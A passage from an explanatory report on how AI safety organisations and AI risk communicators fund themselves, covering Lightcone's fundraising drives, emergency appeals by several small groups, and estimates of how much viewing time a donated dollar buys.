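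On average, organisers valued their events at about twice the cost of hosting them. Habryka therefore multiplied Lighthaven's projected 2025 income of $3.1 million by 1.33 and estimated that its services were worth about $4.1 million to customers, more than the $3.6 million, including interest, that the venue cost to run that year.

This result is fairly robust. Even if customers had valued their events at only 1.4 times the cost of hosting them, Lighthaven would roughly have broken even by this measure. Customers also had a reason to understate the most they would pay, since a lower figure got them a cheaper event. But Habryka assumed that all customers resembled the organisations he had asked, and his calculation leaves out roughly $3 million that SFF and Open Philanthropy had already put into the renovation. The discounts also reduce AI risk only if the events themselves help reduce it.

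Open Philanthropy also surveyed people doing work it considered promising about what had influenced them, then compared each group's benefits with its costs. In 2020 it estimated that LessWrong had cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism together with its forum. Eli Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, thought the surveys were good evidence that LessWrong had mattered to people's careers, but they were weak evidence about harm because Open Philanthropy had mostly invited people who had benefited. He also noted that users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so extra money may improve it much less than the average figures suggest. He guessed that the benefit of additional money falls three to ten times more steeply for LessWrong than for many other grantees, but called that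 range very made-up.

The December appeal quoted many other people's opinions of Lightcone. Mowshowitz called it his top pick in any category, while disclosing that he sat on the board of its former parent organisation and had long relationships with everyone involved. Many of Lightcone's other supporters had similar ties, so they knew its work well but were hardly neutral. Habryka also quoted people who thought good policy groups were a better use of money, and one who recommended against donating at all.

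### Plaques, gardens and T-shirts

Lightcone owns a venue with gardens, benches and meeting rooms, so it can thank donors in ways that most AI safety groups can't. In the first drive, Habryka admitted he had given too little attention to anyone but the very largest donors, and promised to give people more credit.

| Gift in the second drive | Reward |
|---|---|
| Over $1,000 | A limited-edition T-shirt and a place on LessWrong's donor leaderboard |
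| Over $2,000 | A personalised plaque at Lighthaven |
| Over $20,000 | A named structure, such as a meeting room or gazebo |
| Much larger gifts | A named lecture hall or area of the grounds |

Lightcone named the Drethelin Gardens at its Lighthaven campus after the donor who opened the first drive with $150,000, and promised to keep the name for at least two years.

The rewards helped increase at least one gift. A donor to the first drive described nine steps in deciding how much to give, including considering what they had gained from LessWrong and how they would feel if it closed. They arrived at $800 to $900, then rounded up to $1,000, partly for the T-shirt. Lightcone probably spent very little to get the extra $100 or $200.

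Another supporter worried that giving to a place where they went to parties was more like consumption than charity. They were anxious about their savings, had taken a pay cut to work at a research nonprofit and had a large medical bill, but they felt they owed Lightcone a lot for their career. Although Lightcone was very short of money, Habryka advised them to give a symbolic amount and build up their savings first.

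### Salaries and the cost of the forum

During the first drive, a commenter pointed out that $1.4 million for six core staff came to about $230,000 each, and suggested cutting salaries in half while Lightcone was struggling to survive. That would have saved about $700,000 a year, more than a third of the ordinary shortfall.

Habryka's policy is to pay people about 70% of what they could earn in industry, and by late 2025 he had not raised salaries for some time. Another reader observed that Lightcone was asking for about as much as OpenAI pays two or three employees. The comparison supports Habryka's view that his staff could earn more elsewhere, but it doesn't show how many would leave if he paid them less.

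A second critic thought a website like LessWrong could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of $1.4 million. Habryka replied that LessWrong was complex software with many users, and that forums with standard software and little moderation generally decline. New posts had more than tripled during 2025, and many were written by AI and had to be sorted through and rejected by moderators.

The disagreement is about how much staff work LessWrong needs. Hosting and software subscriptions cost about $120,000 a year. Habryka expected the core staff to spend about 65% of their time on LessWrong, which adds about $900,000. The critic is right that Lightcone could keep the pages online for much less, but most of the money pays for moderation and new features. A donor who thinks the forum needs few new features has a good reason to give less. One reader of the first appeal held this view but became more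 optimistic after comparing the site with older versions.

The commenter who proposed the pay cut also thought Lighthaven should charge regular customers nearly the most they would pay. Habryka estimated that this would have raised Lighthaven's 2025 income by about $1 million, turning its shortfall into a surplus. But customers would then have had no reason to be honest about the most they would pay, and little reason to choose Lighthaven over their next best option.

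### The mortgage

Tallinn also holds the mortgage on Lighthaven. Lightcone owes about $20 million and pays only interest, which comes to $1 million a year (about 5%). CinnasVerses, a commenter on a forum critical of the LessWrong community, objected that donors to Lightcone are paying the lender, who could also keep the renovated property if Lightcone stopped paying. CinnasVerses also said the mortgage appeared to be Lightcone's largest expense.

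Lightcone made two interest payments in 2025 totaling $2 million, which was more than its core staff cost. In an ordinary year it budgets more for core staff than for interest. Some of the money Tallinn gives through SFF returns to him as interest.

Tallinn would not obviously gain if Lightcone failed. Habryka once estimated that an ordinary hotel buyer might pay only about $15 million for the property, because they would throw away most of the improvements. At that price, Tallinn could lose up to $5 million on the loan. He also let Lightcone delay a $1 million payment when it couldn't afford it. Still, he is both the largest backer of Lightcone's matching fund and its creditor, and successful drives help keep his loan in good standing.

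### Paying for the forum and the venue together

Several readers wanted to support only part of Lightcone. One would have recommended the Lighthaven venue without reservation but doubted that the LessWrong forum was better than a collection of independent blogs. This reader wished Lightcone would split into two or three organisations. Others valued LessWrong and had little interest in Lighthaven.

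Habryka saw the same fungibility problem with earmarked gifts that Zhang had seen in splitting the LTFF into separate pots. Lightcone already planned to spend well over $1 million on LessWrong, so reserving a gift for the site would make no practical difference. Donors could influence him by telling him their views, which he said he cared about, but he would not promise to avoid new projects.

In October 2025 Lightcone built a website in one week for *Deciding to Win*, a report that urged the Democratic Party to moderate its positions. Some readers disliked seeing this among Lightcone's achievements. The report's team paid market rates, so donors were probably not subsidising the work. The team also asked Lightcone to state that hiring it did not imply support for its other activities. The donor who withdrew their $100,000 thought it was a fragile strategy to help a coalition that didn't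 want to mention Lightcone's name.

### Mikhail Samin's case against donating

Mikhail Samin, who had once donated to Lightcone to thank it for the venue, argued on the EA Forum against donating to it. His main complaint was about who could use Lighthaven, which had hosted a conference where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke. Habryka had also said he would rent the venue to AI companies, perhaps at a higher price, even for recruiting people to make AI more capable. Samin knew donors who regretted their gifts after learning this. They had wanted to support a place that reduced the danger from AI, but now thought its policy was closer to an ordinary hotel's.

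Habryka answered that Lighthaven was not neutral at all. It looked for customers whose work he thought valuable and charged more, potentially far more, to those he thought harmful. Google DeepMind's alignment team might get a substantial discount, Anthropic's would probably pay a small premium, and a team making OpenAI's models more capable would pay a much larger one. An outside group had invited Altman, and Habryka did not want to ban groups for inviting people he disagreed with, because he thought a place for serious discussion would suffer if he did.

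Samin replied that in 2024 Habryka had described the premium as only "maybe somewhat more" than a fair price. Habryka said that his policy had not changed and that Samin kept misrepresenting it. The earlier wording suggests a smaller premium than the later one, but under either description Lightcone would accept some bookings from companies that many of its donors consider dangerous. Donors who object to that on principle have a clear reason not to give, but those who object only to offering these companies a bargain have much less reason for concern.

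Samin's other complaint was about how Habryka had handled information he gave him. Samin had told Habryka about another group's plans and later asked him to use the information only to coordinate with that group. Habryka replied a week later that he had never agreed to this and had already told some people. Samin concluded that Habryka was unsafe to work with. Commenters found this hard to judge because Samin didn't name the group or describe its plans. Two of them said they wouldn't recommend donating to Lightcone either, but found his case unpersuasive or too vague to follow.

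### Whether Lightcone will ask again

During the second drive, a reader asked whether Lightcone would need to fundraise every year, or whether newly rich Anthropic employees would soon cover its costs. Habryka expected their money to make fundraising easier, but he didn't want employees of the leading AI companies to supply more than about 40% to 50% of Lightcone's funding. He regretted relying so heavily on Open Philanthropy, and thought employees who shared a social circle might also withdraw their support together if Lightcone criticised their companies. He made an exception for DeepMind's safety staff, whom he considered more independent.

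In August 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure still listed the 2026 fundraiser on its Every.org profile, and as of early December there is no sign of an appeal for 2027. Lightcone may now have another source of income. Its new platform, Lightcone Commons, charges a 5% fee, which Lightcone waived for the LTFF's money. If it charged that fee on all of the roughly $45 million it expected to distribute in its first round, it would earn about $2.2 million, slightly more than it sought from donors for 2026. Some of that would have to pay for running the platform. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation stopped funding Lightcone two years earlier, is one of the platform's backers, so he may help fund Lightcone again.

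## Appeals by smaller research and advocacy groups, and what became of them

Lightcone could advertise its drives to people who use its forum every week. Smaller AI safety groups usually have to ask for money on someone else's website, and far fewer people follow their work. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, AI Safety Camp, PauseAI US, Apart Research and the Center for AI Policy each said publicly that it was about to run out of money. The Center for AI Policy closed, and the other three carried on.

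### A camp that raises money one edition at a time

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams to try out research projects, and mainly serves people who live outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London. When a reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't fund it, the organisers said they had not applied to Open Philanthropy's grant programmes because none of them fit. Those programmes supported things like university courses and schemes that select highly talented young people. In early 2023 the organisers did ask Open Philanthropy to cover their funding from FTX, and it declined.

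In the winter of 2023–24, AI Safety Camp's organisers were running its ninth edition without any funding. They said they couldn't afford to do that again and would cancel the tenth unless donors paid for it. The camp reported that a month after its first appeal, one donor had decided to give €5,000 and five others had offered $7,000 on Manifund. Manifund returns all pledges if a project misses its minimum, so the camp needed another $21,000 to keep the $7,000. Reaching the minimum would let it help the research leads for the first two and a half months, after which they would finish on their own.

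Manifund's rule protects donors from paying for part of a programme that never happens, but a group can come close to its minimum and receive nothing. To avoid this, the organisers asked Manifund to extend the deadline by two weeks. The drive eventually raised about $60,000, according to a later discussion of AI Safety Camp. The tenth edition went ahead, but the organisers restricted stipends to participants in low-income countries.

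By January 2025, AI Safety Camp was raising money for its eleventh edition. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen told donors what each level of funding would buy. At one point the drive had raised only $6,000 of the $15,000 it needed by 1 February. AI Safety Camp warned that if the drive failed, the organisers would probably take other jobs, and it would be much harder to bring the team back together even if money came later. The drive went on to raise $45,115.

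| Total raised | What it would pay for | Projects | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Help for some projects, but no full programme | 10 | $1,500 |
| $40,000 | The eleventh edition | 25 | $1,600 |
| $70,000 | A third organiser | 35 | $2,000 |
| $300,000 | Stipends for participants | 40 | $7,500 |

The camp's public goal was $300,000, more than seven times what it needed to run. Raising $300,000 instead of $70,000 would have added only five projects, and nearly all the extra money would have gone to stipends. Donors who mainly wanted more people to try AI safety research got the most for their money at lower funding levels, while the stipends were worth more to donors who worried that only people with savings could afford to take part.

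One commenter hesitated to donate because Ellen supports stopping AI development. An organiser replied that the camp had hosted about five projects on stopping or pausing AI in both 2024 and 2025, and about five times as many on other subjects. By those figures, roughly one project in six was about stopping or pausing AI.

AI Safety Camp set a much lower goal of $90,000 for its twelfth edition, with a minimum of $20,000. In late January 2026, with 41 days left, Ellen's Manifund page, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, had no pledges, despite a strong recommendation from Zvi Mowshowitz and a one-to-one match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The match had up to $50,000 remaining and ran until 31 March. To claim it, AI Safety Camp asked donors to email a receipt and agree that SFF could contact them.

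### Apart Research's three weeks

Apart Research trains newcomers through weekend research competitions, then helps the most promising participants turn their ideas into published papers. In 2025 it asked for $954,800 to cover a year, because its money would run out in June. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous twelve months, so raising the same amount again would have left it about $275,000 short.

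| Total raised | What Apart expected to do |
|---|---|
| $120,000 | Stay in the field and build automated tools, but cut staff and all programmes |
| $238,700 | Continue research and events for three months |
| $477,400 | Continue until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | Continue into 2026 |

Apart also said that $5,000 would support one research fellow and $100,000 would lead to four published papers. These prices were averages that assumed Apart would keep operating, though it might have been about to close. At the lowest funding level there would be no fellowship programme, so a $5,000 gift could support a fellow only if other people gave enough to keep Apart's programmes open.

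The budget itself was modest. It had $691,200 for eight full-time staff, or about $86,000 each, compared with about $230,000 for Lightcone's core staff.

In an EA Forum post titled *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a donor who had given Apart about $300 the previous December asked whether it had lost a large grant and whether it had hired too quickly to build up savings. The donor noted that Apart had 21 days to raise nearly $1 million and had so far collected $346 on Manifund. Manifund would not pay out anything until the total reached $10,000.

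Apart Research said it had been confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), but the fund was short of money and turned the request down because of its size. Apart's target was about four-fifths of the $1.2 million that the LTFF is thought to have given all its applicants in 2025. Apart also said that Open Philanthropy had given less than it had hoped for, and that slow replies from funders had left very little time for a public appeal.

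Apart could usually find money for specific research projects, because many foundations and companies pay for those. Its training and community work relied mainly on general grants of about $90,000 to $400,000 from Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF, so a single refusal could cut the year's budget by a tenth to two-fifths.

Apart admitted that it had planned its growth by assuming grants would keep rising as they had from 2022 to 2024. It also thought it should have spent more time with funders in San Francisco and London, who often raised doubts only after they had made their decisions. Apart described the late launch as a minor point, which is hard to accept because it was trying to raise a year's budget in three weeks in the middle of the year, without the late-December rush of donations that helped MIRI.

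Apart Research stayed open, and in a later appeal it reported that it was working at full capacity and wanted money to take on more of its qualified applicants. It suggested gifts of $1,000 to $12,500, far less than it had needed to survive.

### PauseAI US and a single bitcoin

PauseAI US organises protests and lobbies Congress for an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI. It had done little fundraising before November 2024 because SFF had given it several early grants. Its founder, Holly Elmore, then learned that it would receive nothing from SFF's main round, and it had only enough money to last until the end of the year. PauseAI US raised money on Manifund while inviting questions on the EA Forum.

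PauseAI US asked for $150,000 to operate until the middle of 2025. Salaries for three people cost $260,000 a year, and events and running costs brought the total to just under $300,000, or about $25,000 a month. The group reported raising $100,000, enough for about four months instead of six.

Most of the money came from Greg Colbourn, who gave one bitcoin, worth about $90,000 at the time, and encouraged other wealthy people to do the same. He estimated that he could give about 32% more by donating the bitcoin directly, which avoided British capital gains tax. Without his gift, the drive might have funded the group for only a few more weeks. Another donor gave more than he had planned after seeing the group do well in the EA Forum's donation election.

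Michael Dickens, a donor who was confident about the protests, was less sure that the group's lobbying added anything to what others were already doing. Felix De Simone, its lobbyist, replied that he had met 16 congressional offices since August and planned to speak with more than 50 others over the next six months. He said many of the offices had never heard of the risk of people losing control of AI. Donors could later check whether he reached that number, although meeting with offices is still far from securing a treaty.

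Dickens also asked whether he should give to PauseAI US or PauseAI, the international organisation. He would have preferred to give to one organisation and let it decide where the money was most useful, but the two are legally separate. Elmore recommended her own group, PauseAI US, but admitted she was biased. She pointed out that it had three full-time employees and the international organisation had none. Colbourn said he planned to give a similar amount to the international group too.

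PauseAI US later became a registered charity in its own right and closed its Manifund project, which saved it a 5% fee. A more recent appeal asked for $10,000 to buy two years of software that would help supporters call their representatives. The donation page for PauseAI US shows $6,375 from nine people. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, Elmore argued that small gifts matter more to a group like hers because many charitable funders won't support political organisations.

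### The Center for AI Policy closes

The Center for AI Policy also lobbied Congress, but for strong AI safety laws rather than a treaty. In 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote on the EA Forum that all its usual funders had declined to keep supporting it, and that it would have to shut down if it didn't find more money within 30 days. He warned that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard.

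Green-Lowe planned to make his case in six posts. If they were spread over 30 days, a donor who waited to read them all might have given too late.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that the organisation was shutting down after two years because it had not raised the money it needed. Hiring mistakes had also contributed. The staff used their last normal week to finish what they could, including Claudia Wilson's estimate of what it would cost government and companies to carry out the group's proposed law. The newsletter expressed some hope that new donations could revive the organisation, but described it as essentially closed for the foreseeable future.

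### Grassroots groups in 2026

The international PauseAI had grown by 2026. It had run a campaign across 12 national groups, held a conference at the European Parliament, and organised a protest of 300 people in London, which it called the largest AI safety protest so far. But it told readers that its money would run out in October.

One reader asked how PauseAI was explaining this to its volunteers. Local groups mostly look after themselves, but their organisers might want to know whether the central organisation would still exist in six months.

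Its British branch, PauseAI UK, had even less time, because the international group that funded it could do so only until the end of June 2026. The branch mentioned this in a review of its first year. A reader who admired its work with members of Parliament said the review had buried the most important news, and asked whether the branch really had a month to raise £25,000.

These sums are very small by the field's standards. In a drive the previous December, PauseAI asked for €21,000 to give ten volunteers stipends of €2,100 each for 2026, and some supporters offered to match donations until it reached the target.

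Gates published the roundup of grassroots groups on 25 November 2026. It describes a shortage of money at both ordinary charities and 501(c)(4) organisations. American law lets 501(c)(4)s lobby much more than charities, but their donors can't deduct their gifts.

According to Gates, groups that are always short of money learn to think small and pass up ambitious opportunities. Gates wanted donors to act within weeks, but acknowledged that it takes time to move money and more time to turn it into results.

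The PauseAI groups' finances are consistent with this account. But a shortage of money does not show that a group would use donations well, and the roundup is weak evidence of that because the groups largely wrote it themselves. Gates did not endorse every group or its tactics.

### Asking for money to grow

Other groups asked for money when they were in little or no danger of closing. Palisade Research studies catastrophic risks from AI and explains them to policymakers and the public. In December 2025 it had enough money for about seven months. SFF had offered to match donations up to $1,133,000, so reaching that limit would bring in almost $2.3 million. Palisade Research (2025) said the money would help it operate through 2026 and hire four to seven people for research and science communication.

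Palisade was therefore raising money both to survive and to grow. Its seven months gave it time to apply for grants if the public gave too little, time that Apart and the Center for AI Policy did not have.

Forethought researches how society should handle the arrival of AI far more capable than people. When it published its appeal, *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it already had enough money for its basic budget until mid-December 2026. It asked for $3.9 million to expand, or $2.4 million to continue at its planned size until June 2027.

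| | Basic plan | Expansion plan |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | $4.1M | $5.1M |
| Full-time positions | 12.9 | 16.0 |
| Needed to reach June 2027 | $2.4M | $3.9M |

The appeal first described new work, including research on digital rights and on who should govern space, but $2.4 million of the $3.9 million, or about 62%, would fund the basic plan for roughly another six months. The other $1.5 million was for expansion, which would add about three positions in 2026 for $1 million, or some $320,000 each, including spending on fellowships and events.

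Forethought asked for money while it was hiring because it had more good candidates than it could be sure of affording. Unlike most small groups, it had help from Longview and Coefficient Giving, which had both evaluated it and were recommending it to the donors they advise. Its page gives separate instructions for American gifts of more than $100,000, which suggests that it was not counting on many small gifts.

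The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to prevent the worst outcomes that advanced AI could cause, such as conflicts between powerful AI systems that lead to enormous suffering. For 2026, it asked for $400,000 to expand and to keep twelve months of reserves. It hoped to hire three to five people, including one to coordinate its community of researchers and supporters.

If either of these drives fell short, the group would hire fewer people or hold a smaller reserve. The drives were therefore less urgent than an emergency appeal, but also less risky for donors, since Forethought, for example, was very unlikely to close a month after receiving a gift.

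### Why small groups fare differently

The table compares the four groups that appealed because they were about to run out of money. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

| Appeal | Money would last | Sought | Raised | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 2023–24 | Already gone | At least $28,000 | About $60,000 | The tenth edition ran with fewer stipends |
| PauseAI US, 2024 | About six weeks | $150,000 | $100,000 | It became a charity and carried on |
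| AI Safety Camp, 2025 | Already gone | $15,000 to $300,000 | $45,115 | It sought money for a twelfth edition |
| Apart Research, 2025 | Until June | $954,800 | — | It carried on and asked for money to grow |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | 30 days | — | — | It closed |

AI Safety Camp survived largely because it could shrink. It could run ten projects instead of forty, or pay fewer stipends, and remain recognisably the same programme. PauseAI US had only three salaries to cover and found a donor who could pay for several months at once. The Center for AI Policy depended on its staff's relationships with congressional offices, which are much harder to put on hold. This explanation is a guess, because the comparison includes only one closure and omits groups that close without appealing to the public.

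A drive can succeed even when the organization will soon run out of money, as Lightcone's second appeal showed. But Lightcone could turn to hundreds of past donors and to the readers of its forum, while AI Safety Camp had six donors a month into its appeal.

More than 3,500 people had taken part in Apart's events, and if each had given $300, as one past donor did, Apart would have raised over $1 million. But the participants were spread over more than 50 places around the world, and Apart admitted that it had done too little to tell the wider AI safety community about its work. It had also been slow to collect participants' personal stories, which mattered more to donors than it had expected.

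Groups without savings also depend on how quickly funders decide. In 2023, the average LTFF applicant waited two months for an answer. A group with a year's reserves can wait that long and apply elsewhere if it is refused, but one with 30 days of funding left may have to close before it hears back, even if its application would have been approved.

People also start looking for other jobs when they aren't sure they'll be paid, and a late donation may not bring them back. The Center on Long-Term Risk lost its executive director in January 2025 and, in August, one of the two people who had replaced him. It cut back its community work, but its reserves let it continue its research, hold its summer fellowship and plan to hire a new coordinator. AI Safety Camp's organisers had no such reserves, and expected that losing funding for one edition could break up the team permanently.

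## Crowdfunding and monthly patrons for people who explain AI risk

People who make videos and podcasts about AI risk have a regular audience, which Apart Research and AI Safety Camp lacked, so they can ask viewers for a few dollars a month instead of a year's budget all at once. These small payments rarely cover the cost of a channel, though. Where the sums are public, most of the money has come from foundations or a handful of wealthy viewers.

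### How the platforms work

Patreon began with a musician, Jack Conte, who had about 100,000 YouTube subscribers but couldn't cover his costs from advertising. He thought some of his fans would pay for his work directly, according to Contrary Research. Supporters, called patrons, pay every month or each time the creator releases something, and usually get small extras in return. AXRP, a podcast that interviews AI safety researchers, lists three levels of support in *New Patreon tiers + MATS applications* (2024). For $5 a month, patrons can see the host's interview notes. For $20, their names also appear at the end of the videos, and for $50, the host reads their names aloud.

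YouTube memberships work similarly, but viewers pay without leaving YouTube. Writers and podcasters can also sell newsletter subscriptions on Substack. Others use Manifund to raise a fixed sum for one project. Connor Axiotes's *'Making God'* had raised $198,624 of its $293,046 goal for a feature-length documentary by August 2025. In December 2025, Celimon's *Making AI Safety Understandable to Everyday Audiences* sought between $500 and $15,000 for a new YouTube channel and had no pledges with six weeks left.

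Patreon keeps 10% of what new creators earn, according to Jack Righteous, a guide for creators. That is twice Manifund's fee, and card charges are extra.

Americans generally can't take a tax deduction for payments to a creator, because the creator is not a charity. Doom Debates, a YouTube show and podcast about AI risk, gets around this by taking donations through Manifund, which is a charity. A $1,000 gift costs $700 after tax for a donor who can deduct all of it at a 30% rate. The same deduction would save someone paying $5 a month only $18 a year, so the lack of tax relief matters mostly to large donors.

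Patrons can also cancel. In Creator Talks' *I doubled my Patreon earnings in a week*, a creator outside AI safety warns that cancellations follow every big rise in sign-ups. The creator put off major financial decisions until the income settled, which could take a few months. Cancellation figures for AI risk channels do not seem to be public.

### How many patrons pay one salary

Doom Debates pays its producer $120,000 a year, or $10,000 a month. The table shows how many patrons would cover that salary if the platform kept 10% and card fees took another 5%. One Canadian donor to the show put his card fees at 4% to 6%. The last column assumes that 1% of regular viewers become patrons, a rate the show's host, Liron Shapira, has used as an illustration.

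| Monthly pledge | Creator receives | Patrons needed | Regular viewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.85 | 11,765 | 1.2 million |
| $5 | $4.25 | 2,353 | 235,000 |
| $10 | $8.50 | 1,177 | 118,000 |
| $20 | $17.00 | 589 | 59,000 |
| $50 | $42.50 | 236 | 24,000 |

Book and Sword's *Are 80% of Patreon Pledges Hidden?* (2024) describes $1 to $5 a month as the usual pledge for supporting something free on the internet. The average pledge recorded by Graphtreon, a site that tracks Patreon, has always been around $1. But Graphtreon can't count pledges to creators who hide their earnings, and by 2023 it may have recorded only a fifth of Patreon's business, so the true average could be quite different.

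The table is also a little optimistic. Card companies often charge a fixed amount per payment, which takes a larger share of small pledges, and an employer has costs besides the salary. Creators also have to replace patrons who cancel. If 5% of 2,353 patrons left each month, a creator would need about 118 new ones every month to keep the same income.

### What four communicators live on

The four communicators below have very different sources of income. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

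| | Viewers and patrons | Grants | Advertising and sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | About 100 people in his patrons' chat group (2021) | About $300,000 from the LTFF over three years | No income from YouTube (2021) |
| Rational Animations | — | $4,395,132 by 2025 | — |
| Doom Debates | Over $250,000 from 78 donors, plus $4,700 a year in subscriptions | None of the larger grants sought by February 2026 | About $5,000 a year |
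| SciencePetr | — | Future of Life Institute, amount not public | Three videos commissioned by BlueDot |

Miles explains technical ideas in AI safety on his own YouTube channel and on Computerphile, a popular channel about computing. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), he said about 100 people had joined a chat group he had opened to his patrons. If each paid $5 a month, he would have received about $5,100 a year after the same fees, compared with an average of about $100,000 a year from his LTFF grants. This estimate is rough because some patrons may not have joined the group and the membership figure is more than five years old.

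Rational Animations makes animated films, which cost far more than filming a person talking to a camera. Open Philanthropy recommended $285,000 for it in November 2021 and another $1 million in May 2023. For the next grant, from February 2024, Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) lists €1.37 million (about $1.5 million), while Open Philanthropy lists exactly twice as many euros (about $2.98 million). The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy later doubled the grant and Good Ventures' page shows the original amount. At the higher figure, the grant was worth about $124,000 a month over two years. Rational Animations would have needed about 29,000 patrons paying $5 a month to replace it.

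SciencePetr is a newer channel, with about 40,000 subscribers after a few months. Its creator previously made science videos for Palisade Research, one of which reached 800,000 views. He has a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on risks from AI, and commissions from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. His Manifund page lists both and shows how hard it is to build a paying audience from scratch. He thinks that if the channel fails, the most likely reason will be that YouTube kept showing its videos only to existing subscribers.

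### Doom Debates and its largest donor

Shapira has published more about his income than most creators. He started Doom Debates in 2024 and worked on it unpaid, living on savings and income from his software company. After about a year, a viewer gave him one bitcoin, which he used to hire a producer and build a studio. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, Shapira (2026) told a group of newer creators that this kind of luck was probably very rare.

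He also explained why he doesn't rely on advertising or small subscriptions. Advertising brought in about $400 a month, and he estimated that the show needed 25 times as many views to cover its production costs from ads. A few thousand listeners, with 1% of them paying $10 a month, would bring in even less. Instead, he asks viewers for at least $1,000 and calls those who give it "mission partners".

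Manifund's *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk* lists the donations as of 3 September 2026. The totals are calculated from the ranges on the page.

| Amount given | Viewers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 1 | $200,000 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 3 | $45,000 |
| $1,000 to $5,000 | 22 | $22,000 to $110,000 |
| $10 to $500 | 52 | $520 to $26,000 |

The largest donor gave between half and three-quarters of the money. The 52 smallest donors made up two-thirds of the list but gave less than 9%. Viewers fund almost all of the show, but it depends on one of them about as heavily as many nonprofits depend on their largest foundation.

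The show spends $150,000 a year, and advertising and subscriptions cover about 6% of that. Shapira has promised to take no pay through 2027. If he paid himself as much as his producer, the budget would be $270,000. In August 2026, he asked in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* for another $50,000 to keep the same pace through the end of the year. A single gift of that size arrived within weeks. He told a donor that if the money ran out, he would carry on alone, with fewer episodes and fewer well-known guests.

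Another donor wanted to give $50 to $100 every month, but the only recurring payment Shapira could accept was the $10 subscription. A monthly option at that level could bring in up to $1,200 a year from one person, about a quarter of what the show earns from all its subscriptions.

### Advertising and sponsorship

Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk on the channel AI Species, commented on the EA Forum that YouTube advertising pays roughly $3 to $10 per thousand views for long videos. He earned about $4 per thousand on a 10-minute video and $7 on a 40-minute one. Sponsors typically pay 5 to 10 times the advertising rate, so he thought a video with a million views could bring in $30,000 to $70,000. To earn that much after fees, a creator would need about 590 to 1,370 patrons each paying $5 a month for a year. Short videos earn a tenth to a hundredth as much per view as long ones.

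Some of the sponsors are AI safety groups. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they were approaching science educators and people who already post about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, which has more than 20 million YouTube subscribers. One of the groups was ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence. A group that sponsors an established channel reaches its audience immediately, while a new channel may take years to build one.

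### How much viewing time a dollar buys

A donor choosing between channels would like to know how much each one achieves with the money. Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, and Austin Chen, who helps run it, published an estimate in September 2025. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, measured the time people spent watching each channel, adjusted it for quality and divided by the cost:

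Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The last three factors are judgments. The audience factor is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or useful skills. Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across, with an average Robert Miles video set at 1. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear.

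Suppose a 20-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch 33% of it on average, for a total of 660,000 minutes. Multiplying by an audience factor of 4, fidelity of 0.5 and alignment of 0.75 gives 990,000 quality-adjusted minutes. If the video cost $5,000, that is 198 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch asked creators for their viewing figures and, where he had none, assumed that people watched 33% of each video. He counted unpaid work as a cost, valued at the salary the creator could have earned, and subtracted advertising and sponsorship income. He estimated that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He calculated that a dollar would buy 10 ordinary minutes if spent paying people the average global wage to watch, and about 8 if spent on a Super Bowl advertisement, or 24 after adjusting for the advertisement's mostly American audience.

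AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, both of which earn money from their audiences, were among the most cost-effective channels. AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, was also among them. Its first big video, about the *AI 2027* scenario whose website Lightcone built, cost about $126,000. Rational Animations came eighth, mainly because it had spent more than all the other channels combined.

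Subtracting income makes sense for judging what past donations achieved, but it can mislead someone deciding where to give next. Abramovitch put Cognitive Revolution's cost at $750,000 and its income at $500,000. Dividing by the remaining $250,000 instead of the full cost triples its score. A channel whose income covered nearly all its costs would have a very high score, even if it had no use for another donation. Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured average results rather than what additional money would do.

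### Objections to the estimate

Creators quickly found errors in the data. Miles said the estimate put his funding at $1 million when it was closer to $300,000, and left out his Computerphile videos. Including them raised his viewing time from about 32 million minutes to between 121 million and 144 million. He calculated that the two corrections made him 12 to 15 times as cost-effective as estimated. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time. Even if that figure is right, leaving out the videos made the estimate of Miles's cost-effectiveness about four times too low.

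Michaël Trazzi, who runs the podcast The Inside View and posts short clips on TikTok, found that Abramovitch had underestimated his TikTok viewing time by a factor of about ten. Abramovitch had asked Trazzi for viewing minutes but received only view counts, so he estimated the minutes. With the corrected viewing time and Abramovitch's estimate of the cost, the clips got 160 viewer minutes per dollar instead of 18, before any adjustment for quality.

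The quality factors made as much difference as the data. Abramovitch gave the clips an overall quality of 0.1, because he thought TikTok viewers paid little attention and short clips explained ideas badly. Trazzi put it at about 1, arguing that most of the viewing time came from clips over a minute long and that 61% of his audience was over 35. The corrected result is 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar with Abramovitch's weights and 160 with Trazzi's.

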